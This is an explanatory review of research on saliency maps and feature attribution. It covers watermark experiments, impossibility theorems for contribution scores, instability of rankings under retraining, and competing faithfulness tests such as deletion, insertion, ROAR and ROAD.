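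This test measures whether a new network can use the information in the marked pixels. The original network may have relied on other pixels, and a map that is faithful to an unusual network could score badly. Shah and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using artificial images in which they knew where the evidence was. In the simplest version, each input had ten positions. Five could carry the signal, but only one did in any given input. Standard networks classified every input correctly, but their gradients were equally large at all five positions, consistent with the proof mentioned earlier. Adversarially trained networks had large gradients only at the position with the signal.

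### Classifiers trained with watermarks

*Feature salience*, by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, tested whether saliency maps reveal what a network has learned about a particular feature. The experiment follows up a well-known discovery, discussed later, in which LRP maps led researchers to notice a watermark associated with one class.

Clark and colleagues made three training sets from 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the class-linked set, a translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the balanced set, it appeared on half the pictures of each animal. The third set had no watermarks. The researchers trained 25 small convolutional networks on each set, one for each combination of five data splits and five random starting points.

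The networks learned different things. The researchers measured performance as the chance that a random picture of one class gets a higher score for that class than a random picture of the other, where 50% is guessing. The class-linked networks reached 92.3% on class-linked test images but 79.0% on balanced ones. The balanced networks reached between 88.6% and 89.2% on all three kinds of test image, so they did not depend on the link.

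The researchers then computed maps for the same test pictures, with and without the watermark, by five methods: deconvolution, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a related method that samples points between baseline and input), and two versions of LRP. For each map, they divided the average absolute score in the watermarked area by the average absolute score over the whole picture. The table gives the mean ratios for cat pictures with the watermark.

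| Method | Class-linked training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| Epsilon-LRP | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| Alpha-beta LRP | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

Without the watermark, the same pictures all gave ratios between 0.99 and 1.24. Across the three kinds of training, the presence of the watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variance in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark was class-linked or balanced in training explained only 2% to 3%. This difference was statistically significant and in the expected direction, but far too small to identify the kind of training from a single map. An edge detector gave a ratio of 1.79 for the watermarked cat pictures.

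Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect salient structure in the test image, such as brightness and sharp edges. A second study, on 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, changed the lightness of whole images and gave similar results. For every method except deconvolution, brightening a picture raised the share of the scores attributed to lightness, regardless of how the networks had been trained.

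### Inverted colours

The watermark brightened the picture, which raised the pixel values in the usual coding. To separate brightness from edges, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with black coded as 1 and white as 0. The pictures looked the same, and newly trained networks performed about as well as before. But the watermark now lowered the ratio for Gradient SHAP and epsilon-LRP in all three kinds of training. It also lowered the ratio for integrated gradients, except in networks trained without watermarks, where the ratio did not visibly shift. Deconvolution and alpha-beta LRP still gave the watermark more weight, as the edge detector did.

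The reversal fits the earlier algebra of recoding. Zero now represented white instead of black, so a bright watermark was close to the baseline and received small scores. Each map may have correctly shown contributions relative to its own baseline, but someone looking for a watermark problem could have found it with the first coding and missed it with the second.

### Limits of the watermark experiment

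The 45% to 67% figure is weaker evidence against the maps than it first appears, because a contribution score is supposed to depend on the input. Suppose a linear classifier gives a pixel a weight of 2 and a watermark brightens the pixel from 0.3 to 0.8. The pixel's contribution rises from 0.6 to 1.6, regardless of how the classifier got that weight. The presence of the watermark should therefore explain much of the variance. The 2% to 3% figure is stronger evidence against the maps, because the two groups of networks used the watermark so differently.

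Even so, taking absolute values may have hidden part of that difference. If two watermark pixels contribute 2 points each to the dog score, the watermark adds 4 points. If one contributes 2 and the other −2, it adds nothing. With absolute values, both cases give the same ratio. In a class-linked network the contributions should add up in favour of "dog", while in a balanced network they should largely cancel. Clark and colleagues discarded the signs because they wanted a measure of importance that favoured neither class. Many heat maps also omit the signs, but Sundararajan and Taly had already found that they carry much of the information about the model. The experiment therefore shows that the size of the scores does not reveal whether a watermark was class-linked, but leaves open whether their signed sum would.

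A high score in the other two groups is not necessarily a mistake either. A balanced network may use the watermark as a suppressor variable. Networks trained without watermarks may react to one because it is unfamiliar. These networks scored 89.8% on clean pictures but 84.7% on the class-linked test set, so the watermark did affect their outputs. One could test the maps' accuracy by removing the watermark from each picture and comparing the change in the class score with the total score the map had given the watermark. The experiment did not include this comparison.

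The researchers used each method's default settings, since tuning a method to find the right answer requires knowing the answer. This matches ordinary practice, but it means that the results for methods that use a baseline depend on that baseline being zero. If the baseline had been the same picture without the watermark, integrated gradients would have given scores only to pixels that the watermark changed, and those scores would have added up to the watermark's effect on the output. Outside an experiment, however, a developer rarely has a version without the watermark.

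All the networks in the watermark study had three convolutional layers, and larger networks might give different results. The tests also left out raw gradients and Grad-CAM, the two methods that did best in the original randomization tests. But the tested methods are in common use, and a person who saw the watermark highlighted in one of their maps could not have told whether the network had learned to associate it with dogs. Testing the networks on balanced pictures did reveal whether they had learned the association, because only the class-linked networks got much worse.

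## What can be proved about the conclusions a saliency map supports?

Suppose a model has one feature, x, and outputs |x − 0.5|. The output is 0.5 both at x = 1 and at a baseline of 0, so integrated gradients gives the feature a score of 0. A model that always outputs 0.5 gets the same score, even though the first model's output rises as fast as x does at x = 1. A positive score can also be misleading. The function 1 − |x − 0.6| outputs 0.4 at the baseline and 0.6 at x = 1, so the score is 0.2, but increasing x further lowers the output.

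Every method with completeness gives these scores, because a model's only feature has to receive the whole difference from the baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem extends to models with many features. They show that for some common purposes, contribution scores are not guaranteed to be better than a guess.

### Scores as evidence about a model's behaviour

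The theorem covers attribution methods that have completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and the usual version of SHAP have both properties. In these additive models, the two properties determine each feature's score, which is its function's value at the input minus that function's average over the baseline. Running a second such method with the same baseline therefore gives the same scores.

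Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of a score as a hypothesis test. The user chooses between two descriptions of how the output responds when one feature moves by up to δ and the others stay fixed. For a loan applicant, the descriptions might be "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". A developer worried about a watermark would compare "the output does not change" with "the output changes by at least ε". The user sees only the scores and may randomize the choice.

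Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the first description, that the user chooses it. Sensitivity is the corresponding probability for the second description. Someone who ignores the scores and picks the second description with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1. The theorem states that no rule based on the scores can do better:

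specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

The result depends on two assumptions. First, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of values in question. A black baseline satisfies this for a small change to a bright pixel but not to a black pixel, which always scores 0 anyway. Second, the set of possible models must include functions that behave in either way near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks can represent all such functions.

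The proof uses two models that behave differently but have the same score. Suppose the input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the user cares about values from 0.9 to 1.1. Each model's output follows straight lines between the values listed below.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Score at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Falling | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

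A user who sees a score of 0 and chooses "falls" with probability h does so for both models, so the specificity is at most 1 − h and the sensitivity is at most h. Changing either model's slope between 0 and 0.9 could give it any other score without affecting its behaviour near 1.

The theorem does not apply to linear models because their slope near the input is the same as their slope between the baseline and the input. A weaker assumption than linearity can also be enough, since a user who knows only that the output always moves in one direction as a feature increases can tell which direction from the sign of the score.

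People draw conclusions that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. But suppose a rule raises the outcome by 1 on its own and lowers it by 1 when another rule is already in force. Its Shapley value is 0, although removing it changes the outcome in both cases.

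### From the worst case to typical models

Specificity and sensitivity are both defined by the least favourable model, so a single misleading pair is enough to prove the theorem. Trained networks might rarely resemble such a pair, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied how often scores mislead on average. They started with the functions axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They proved that the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs for 25% to 50% of these functions when the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between ½ and 1.

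For example, let n be 2 and the baseline be −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The function x² − x has a slope of 1 at x = 1, but its score is −0.64. The signs disagree whenever a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time. The proof assumes that the baseline values average to zero, but the stated result omits this condition, and the lower limit of 25% fails without it. With a single baseline of 0.9, the signs disagree for only about 1% of the functions, because the score then describes a change close to the input.

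The experiments used five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs). For each dataset, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting points and computed scores for 20 test examples. To find out how a network actually behaved, they varied one feature in 20 steps, up to 10% of its full span in each direction, and ran the network at each step.

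In the recourse task, the test had to determine whether increasing the feature gave a higher average output than decreasing it. It predicted "yes" when the score exceeded a threshold. In the spurious-feature task, the test had to determine whether the output was among the 20% most sensitive to changes in the feature, and it used the absolute value of the score. The experiments covered 40 thresholds for each task, so a badly chosen threshold cannot explain the results.

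| Methods | Tabular data | Images |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and integrated gradients | Close to guessing in almost every test | Close to guessing |
| Raw gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME | Much better than guessing in some tests, close to it in others | Close to guessing |

Integrated gradients generally did worse when its baseline was the average input than when it was the lowest value of every feature. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the gradient methods did better on tabular data because networks trained on it are often simple, so the slope at the input also describes the effect of larger changes to the input.

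The tabular results are the more convincing evidence against contribution scores, since results from other methods show that the tasks were solvable. The image results are harder to interpret. Each feature was a single pixel, and the researchers sampled only ten pixels. Very small changes sometimes had no effect on the computed output. A person looking at a heat map usually asks about a whole region, which this experiment did not test.

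### What the raw gradient guarantees

The raw gradient lacks completeness, so the theorem does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, if δ is small enough, the gradient can distinguish a feature that changes the output by at most δε/2 from one that changes it by more than δε. Contribution scores cannot do this even for a tiny δ, because they depend on the output at a distant baseline.

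The proof chooses δ separately for each model, however. No single value works for all differentiable models, because a model can be flat at the input and still climb steeply within δ of it, however small δ is. If the gradients of a class of models change by at most β per unit of distance, the guarantee holds for the whole class with δ = ε/(2β), and the user only has to check whether the gradient is larger than 3ε/4.

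Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, base their theory on this dependence on background knowledge. They start with all the functions a user considers possible. The model's prediction for an input excludes the functions with a different output there, and the explanation then excludes those that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability over a random sample of other inputs, it rules out some combination of outputs on that sample that the prediction alone allowed.

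A user who knows that a model is linear can determine the whole function from its gradient and one prediction, so the gradient is informative. If the user already knows that the gradient must be (1, 1, …, 1), seeing it adds nothing. A decision tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Seeing a zero gradient rules out trees with a cut exactly at the input, but the user learns nothing about the outputs at other points, so the gradient is uninformative.

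The gradient is also uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. Given any such function with the correct prediction at the explained input, and any finite sample of other inputs, we can reshape the function inside a ball around the explained input so that its gradient there matches the explanation and its prediction stays the same. If the ball is small enough to contain none of the sampled inputs, the function's outputs on them don't change. Knowing the gradient therefore doesn't rule out any outputs on the sample.

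Limiting the size of the gradient does not change this. For an input x₀, adding sin(1000(x − x₀))/1000 near x₀ raises the slope there by 1 but moves the output by at most 0.001. The ripple's second derivative reaches 1,000, though, so a limit on curvature excludes it. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, then over a step of length d in a given direction,

change in output = slope × d, plus or minus at most βd²/2.

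With a slope of 2 and β = 4, a step of 0.5 raises the output by 0.5 to 1.5, and any step shorter than 1 must raise it. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for functions with such limits on gradient and curvature, and for polynomials with limits on their degree and coefficients.

The same inequality shows that a large enough contribution score can reveal the direction of the slope. For a model with one feature and a baseline at distance d below the input, the score differs from slope × d by at most βd²/2. With d = 1 and β = 4, a score above 2 guarantees that the output is rising at the input, but with a score of 1 the output could be rising or falling. The bound grows with the square of the distance, so the guarantee quickly becomes useless as the baseline moves away from the input.

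ReLU networks have no curvature limit. Günther and colleagues show that gradients are still informative for piecewise linear functions if the user knows where the pieces are or knows that the gradient is stable around the input. For a ReLU network, a developer could supply this information by reporting how far the input can move before the network's effective weights change.

When a function is likely to have small ripples, comparing its outputs at two separate points can be more informative than taking its gradient. If a function stays within ε of a linear function, tiny ripples can still give it any gradient at a single point. But over a step of length 1, the change in its output matches that of the linear function to within 2ε.

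### SHAP, trees and repeated explanations

Günther and colleagues obtain similar results for SHAP. Its scores are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative if the user knows a limit on the depth. The scores are uninformative even for sums of one-feature trees, where SHAP correctly recovers each feature's contribution at the input. A correct score for one input does not constrain a deep tree at other inputs, because the tree can isolate each point in any finite set in its own tiny box.

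Collecting more explanations does not solve this problem. A sufficiently flexible function can match any finite number of gradients or SHAP explanations and still produce any combination of outputs on a random sample. The same limit applies to the common practice of averaging SHAP scores over many inputs to understand a model as a whole.

A counterfactual explanation can avoid this problem if it is certain to be the nearest input with a different label. Every closer input must then have the original label, which is informative even for arbitrary differentiable functions. The search methods used in practice don't guarantee finding the nearest such input.

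In these theorems, an explanation is "uninformative" if it doesn't let the user exclude any combination of outputs with certainty. It may still make some combinations much less likely, given how people train networks. Günther and colleagues leave explanations that work with high probability to future research, and they accept that uninformative explanations can help with debugging and exploring data. An explanation counts as "informative" if it rules out even a little behaviour in a tiny neighbourhood. The theory covers tabular data, and its application to image or language models is still open.

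### Rankings that change with retraining

The theorem about contribution scores does not apply to linear models, but strongly correlated features still cause a problem for them. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are nearly identical in the data. The models 2x₁ and 2x₂ then make nearly identical predictions, but x₁ is the more important feature in the first and x₂ in the second. Retraining may produce either model.

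*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that in such cases no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking places one feature above another whenever the model gives it more importance. Importance here is a single number per feature for the whole model, such as its average absolute SHAP score. A stable ranking is the same for every retrained model. A ranking is complete, in the paper's sense, if it decides the order of every pair of features, which is unrelated to scores adding up to the output.

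The proof is that ranking x₁ above x₂ contradicts the model 2x₂, while ranking x₂ above x₁ contradicts 2x₁. The same argument works for any two features that two acceptable models rank in opposite orders. A tie contradicts neither model, which is why Caraker and colleagues recommend ties for interchangeable features. By their definition, though, a tie is not faithful to either model, because it does not put the more important feature first.

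If two features play exactly symmetrical roles in the data and in training, either is equally likely to rank above the other. In simulations by Caraker and colleagues with equally important features, the order reversed between about half of the retrained models, whether the correlation was 0.5 or 0.99. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. How different two features must be for their order to become stable is less clear. When the correlation was 0.9 and the features' true effects differed by 0.2, the order reversed 48% of the time in one of their simulations and 0% in another.

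The proposed remedy is to train several models and average their feature importances. In simulated data, averaging over 25 models reduced reversals between correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%. The theorem does not apply to training methods that always produce the same model or that have a built-in preference for certain features. For neural networks, the conclusion depends on whether training tends to make one feature in each correlated group dominant.

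A ranking can still be correct about the model it describes. Caraker and colleagues consider a lender whose notices to rejected applicants cite low income or high debt, depending on the random seed used in training. If the two models weigh income and debt differently, each notice may be correct for its own model. The theorem matters when someone draws a wider conclusion, such as that income matters more than debt in the data, or that an audit of one model will still hold after retraining.

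The proof also applies to the scores in a single saliency map, since it requires only two models that rank two features differently. Neighbouring pixels are usually highly correlated, so the ranking of pixels within a highlighted patch may well change with retraining even if the patch does not.

### Querying the model directly

A person with a specific question about one model can often answer it by running the model. To find out whether paying off 1,000 dollars of debt would change a loan decision, a lender can lower the debt entry by that amount and look at the new output. In Bilodeau and colleagues' recourse experiment, 20 runs per feature were enough to establish the answer that the scores were supposed to predict. For the same tables, they computed SHAP scores by combining 100 background examples with 500 subsets of features. This took up to 50,000 runs per explanation and reduced the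 results to one number per feature.

Direct queries have a guaranteed minimum probability of detecting a rise in the output if the output cannot change too quickly. Suppose it changes by at most 1 per unit of a feature, and a developer wants to detect a rise of 0.01 anywhere within a range of 0.05. If the output rises by 0.01 at some point, it must be above its starting value over at least a fifth of the range. Each run at a random point therefore detects the rise with probability at least 0.2, and 11 independent runs detect it with probability over 90%. If the output never rises, the test gives no false positives.

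The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as ten watermark pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 runs are enough, assuming that the output peaks well inside the range of every feature. If it peaks where all ten features have moved as far as they can, the region to find is about a thousand times smaller, and the same detection rate takes about 22 million random runs. A developer who already suspects the watermark can instead compare the picture with a copy that lacks it, which takes one extra run.

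LIME and sampling versions of SHAP also query the model, with random sets of features hidden. *The Query Channel* (2026) treats these queries as messages sent through a noisy channel, which can carry only a limited amount of information. If an explanation contains more information than the queries can carry, no procedure can recover it reliably, even when a simple and correct explanation exists.

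A developer can use queries to test whether the watermark matters, but must first think to check for it. Editing one recorded value also leaves out the changes that would come with it in the real world, such as the savings spent on paying off a debt.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) defines a feature's responsiveness as the probability that a person can obtain the desired prediction by changing that feature. In the paper's lending experiments, the features that SHAP and LIME ranked as most important included some that could not have improved the applicant's outcome. The standard methods also produced reasons for applicants who could not change their predictions at all.

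## How is faithfulness measured, and do the measures agree?

Most faithfulness tests change the input and measure how the output changes. If a map is faithful, removing a high-scoring region should change the output more than removing a low-scoring one. The results depend on what replaces the removed region, whether the test removes features or restores them, and which output the researcher records.

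### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two of the most widely used tests. The deletion test removes pixels from the image in steps, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. A good map makes the probability fall quickly, so the area under the probability curve should be small. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so the probability should rise quickly and the area should be large.

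Suppose a photograph has four patches, which show the heads and bodies of two dogs, A and B. A network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 if both the head and the body of at least one dog are visible, and 0.1 otherwise. Map 1 ranks the patches head A, body A, head B, body B. Map 2 ranks them head A, head B, body A, body B.

| Test | Start | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
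| Deletion, map 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Deletion, map 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Insertion, map 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Insertion, map 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Averaging the probabilities at the two ends of each step, then averaging over the four steps, gives the area. For map 1 in the deletion test, this is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1)/4 = 0.6. Map 2 does better at deletion because hiding both heads stops the network from recognising a dog, while map 1 does better at insertion because the network needs only one whole dog to recognise it.

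Real methods also rank differently on the two tests. In the ImageNet results of *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), epsilon-LRP and DeepLIFT had the best deletion score, 0.014, but their insertion score of 0.28 was near the bottom. The best insertion score, 0.50, went to RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with the tests. RISE hides random parts of an image many times and scores each pixel by the average class probability when that pixel is visible, which is close to what the insertion test measures. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that sharply concentrated maps tend to do better at deletion and spread-out maps at insertion. The paper favors deletion because that test starts with the real image and changes it only slightly in the first steps.

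### Inputs unlike the training data

The network may react to whatever replaces the removed pixels, as it may to the grey square in occlusion. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may mistake an oval region restored on a plain background for a balloon. They therefore start the insertion test from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion, they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

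To measure how much such replacements matter, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information about the class remained, and the original network failed largely because it had never seen such pictures. A steep deletion curve can therefore mean that the map found important pixels, or only that the network handles the replaced pixels badly.

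### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They compute a saliency map for every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and train five networks from scratch on each altered dataset. A better map should cause a larger drop in these networks' accuracy. They tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on three sets of photographs and compared them with a random ranking and an edge detector.

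Raw gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking, at every level of removal and on all three datasets. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, did not help. Two variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging, and VarGrad uses their variance across the copies. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image.

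Like the retraining test of Shah and colleagues, ROAR measures newly trained networks rather than the one each map explains. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes it as more of an indicator of the key features in the dataset. Suppose two features are exact copies and a model uses only the first. A faithful map gives the first feature the whole score. When that feature is removed, a retrained model uses the copy and is just as accurate, so ROAR counts the map as a failure.

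Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model from the original, but they argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If features are redundant, accuracy should fall suddenly once the last copy is removed, which is one reason they test several levels of removal.

A demonstration on artificial data shows how the two kinds of test differ. Four of 16 features carried information about the class, and all 16 contained the same strong disturbance. Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 uninformative features first, which they considered the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they treated as a false alarm. With retraining, as in ROAR, accuracy held until the informative features began to disappear. But a least-squares model trained on such data generally gives weight to the uninformative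 features, known as suppressor variables, because they help cancel the disturbance. The test without retraining therefore correctly detected that the original model depended on them, even though ROAR was right about the data.

Later work also gives only partial support to the finding that popular methods are no better than random. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. With integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM and several other methods identified pixels whose removal reduced accuracy. The paper suggests that smooth maps may have had an advantage, and smoothing the maps from its own method improved their result.

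### Masks that give away the class

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another fault in ROAR. The shape of the removed area can reveal the class. For example, a network might have to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and the program paints over it. The retrained network can then get the answer from the position of the painted area, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

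This happens with real photographs. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which are black-and-white pictures showing which pixels the saliency method had selected. The network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed area harder to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all their values together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot recognise the pattern.

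With a constant fill, ranking the methods by removing the most important pixels first had almost no correlation with ranking them by removing the least important first (rank correlation −0.01). With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining also made little difference to the rankings with the new fill, so ROAD leaves it out and needs less than 1% of ROAR's computing time. Among four versions of integrated gradients, the SmoothGrad version now ranked first and the VarGrad version last, nearly the reverse of what Hooker and colleagues had found on larger photographs.

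*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that ROAD's fill relies on properties of images, so the method does not carry over to text or tables. Averaging neighbours may also leave much of an object recognisable, a concern that led Petsiuk and colleagues to decide against blurring in their deletion test.

Blurring a saliency map also tends to improve its score on both tests. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that the blurred map scored better than the original in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. The blurring used neither the model nor the image, so it could not add information about the model. They conclude that a better score does not prove that a map contains more of this information.

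That conclusion is correct, but some improvements may still be real. Averaging noisy measurements also adds no information, yet it often gives a better estimate. Their comparison of two kinds of random removal is stronger evidence of bias. On photographs of birds, removing a random half of the pixels left retrained networks with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left them with 28%. Neither choice of pixels used the model, so a method can score well in ROAR by removing compact areas. This may be why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well.

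### Overlap with the object

Localisation tests compare a map with a region that a person has marked. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside the region. Another measure is the share of the map's total score that lies inside. These tests take little compute and need no altered images, but they measure agreement with a person. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a car partly by the road. A faithful map would highlight the road and score lower because the road is outside the region marked as the car.

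In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (October 2026), Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues tested whether improvements in localisation come with improvements in faithfulness. They trained networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 scans from 233 patients. For some networks, they added a training objective that rewarded a match between the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped scan and the original scan's map, flipped or cropped the same way. They did not use radiologists' tumour outlines in training.

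| Measure | Ordinary training | Extra objective |
|---|---|---|
| Highest point inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the score inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation measures improved, while one faithfulness measure improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion were no larger than the variation between groups of patients, so the study shows neither a consistent gain in faithfulness nor a loss. The study also compares different networks. A network that is more robust to missing pixels has a larger deletion area even if its maps are equally good, so these scores partly depend on the network.

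The results for pituitary tumours show why poor localisation need not be a fault in the map. Both kinds of network classified about 94% of these tumours correctly, but the map's highest point was inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. Earlier research had found that a model can predict the tumour type in this dataset from areas of the scan outside the tumour. If these networks used those areas, a faithful map would highlight them.

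### Criteria that reverse each other

Reasonable criteria for faithfulness can disagree even when the model and the way of removing features are fixed. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (November 2026) proved this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* with a four-feature model whose full score is 20. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. The features also interact. When only two are kept, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4.

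The comparison covers three maps and uses three criteria. Infidelity is the average squared difference between each feature's score and the effect of removing that feature. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only the map's top two features remain, and comprehensiveness is the drop when those two are removed.

| Map | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
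|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each map is best by one of the three criteria. The first map perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features are the worst choice by the other two criteria. The scores contain no measurement error, so more careful measurement would not settle which map is best.

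Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the map is meant to show. It could be that the scores predict the effects of changes, that the prediction depends on the highlighted features, or that those features are enough to support the prediction. Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) are more critical in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, arguing that implicit assumptions in existing evaluations prevent them from comparing saliency maps fairly or meaningfully. The four-feature example supports Shanklin and colleagues' view, since each criterion gives a clear answer once the meaning of the map is specified.

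### Replacement values in breast scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a case study from September 2026, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen measured how much the replacement value affects the ranking of methods. They used a transformer that classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. They replaced patches with an extreme dark value, an extreme bright value or the darkest value in the scan. As a fourth option, they blocked the transformer's attention to the patch, which removes it from the computation without replacing it. The table gives deletion areas for three of these options, where lower is better.

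| Ranking of patches | Extreme dark value | Darkest value in the scan | Blocked attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout combines attention weights across layers with gradients. With the extreme dark value, all the methods look about as good as a random ranking, because almost any patch set to that value disrupts the network. With blocked attention, the same maps clearly beat a random ranking. Testing only with the extreme dark value could therefore have led to the conclusion that none of the methods worked. The top two methods swap places between columns, but their confidence intervals overlap, so the change in their distance from random matters more than the change in their order.

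The study also found that part of a method's apparent advantage can come from making its map for a specific class. Some attention-based methods produce one map for all classes. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the classes to make the comparison fairer, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than the score for the plain attention maps. The model was right on only 57% of the test scans, and the study covered one task, so the ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere.

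### Why this class and not that one?

Deletion and insertion usually track the probability of a single class. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, object that people often want to know why a network chose one class over another, such as "sports car" over "convertible". Removing the wheels might lower both class scores by the same amount and move probability to "boat". A map that highlights the wheels would then score well on deletion, even though the wheels don't affect the network's choice between the two kinds of car.

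Four measures have been proposed for different comparisons. The simplest uses a saliency map of why the network prefers one class to another. It removes the highest-scoring pixels in steps of 10% and records how far the difference between the two classes' probabilities shifts towards the rival class. The other three cover groups of classes, as in "why a car?", "why a car and not a truck?" and "why a sports car and not another car?".

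Iterated integrated attributions, a method that combines gradients from several layers, did best on all four new measures across several networks and photograph collections. It came only third on an older contrastive measure. Elisha and colleagues, some of whom developed the method, take this as a sign that the older measure is flawed. The result could equally mean that the new measures give higher scores to the kind of map their method produces. But their argument for contrastive tests does not depend on the ranking.

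### When the methods disagree

People who use saliency maps rarely run these tests, but they notice when two methods give different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They counted it as disagreement if the methods chose different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not if the scores only differed in size. One described a loan refusal in which one method showed a past bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against.

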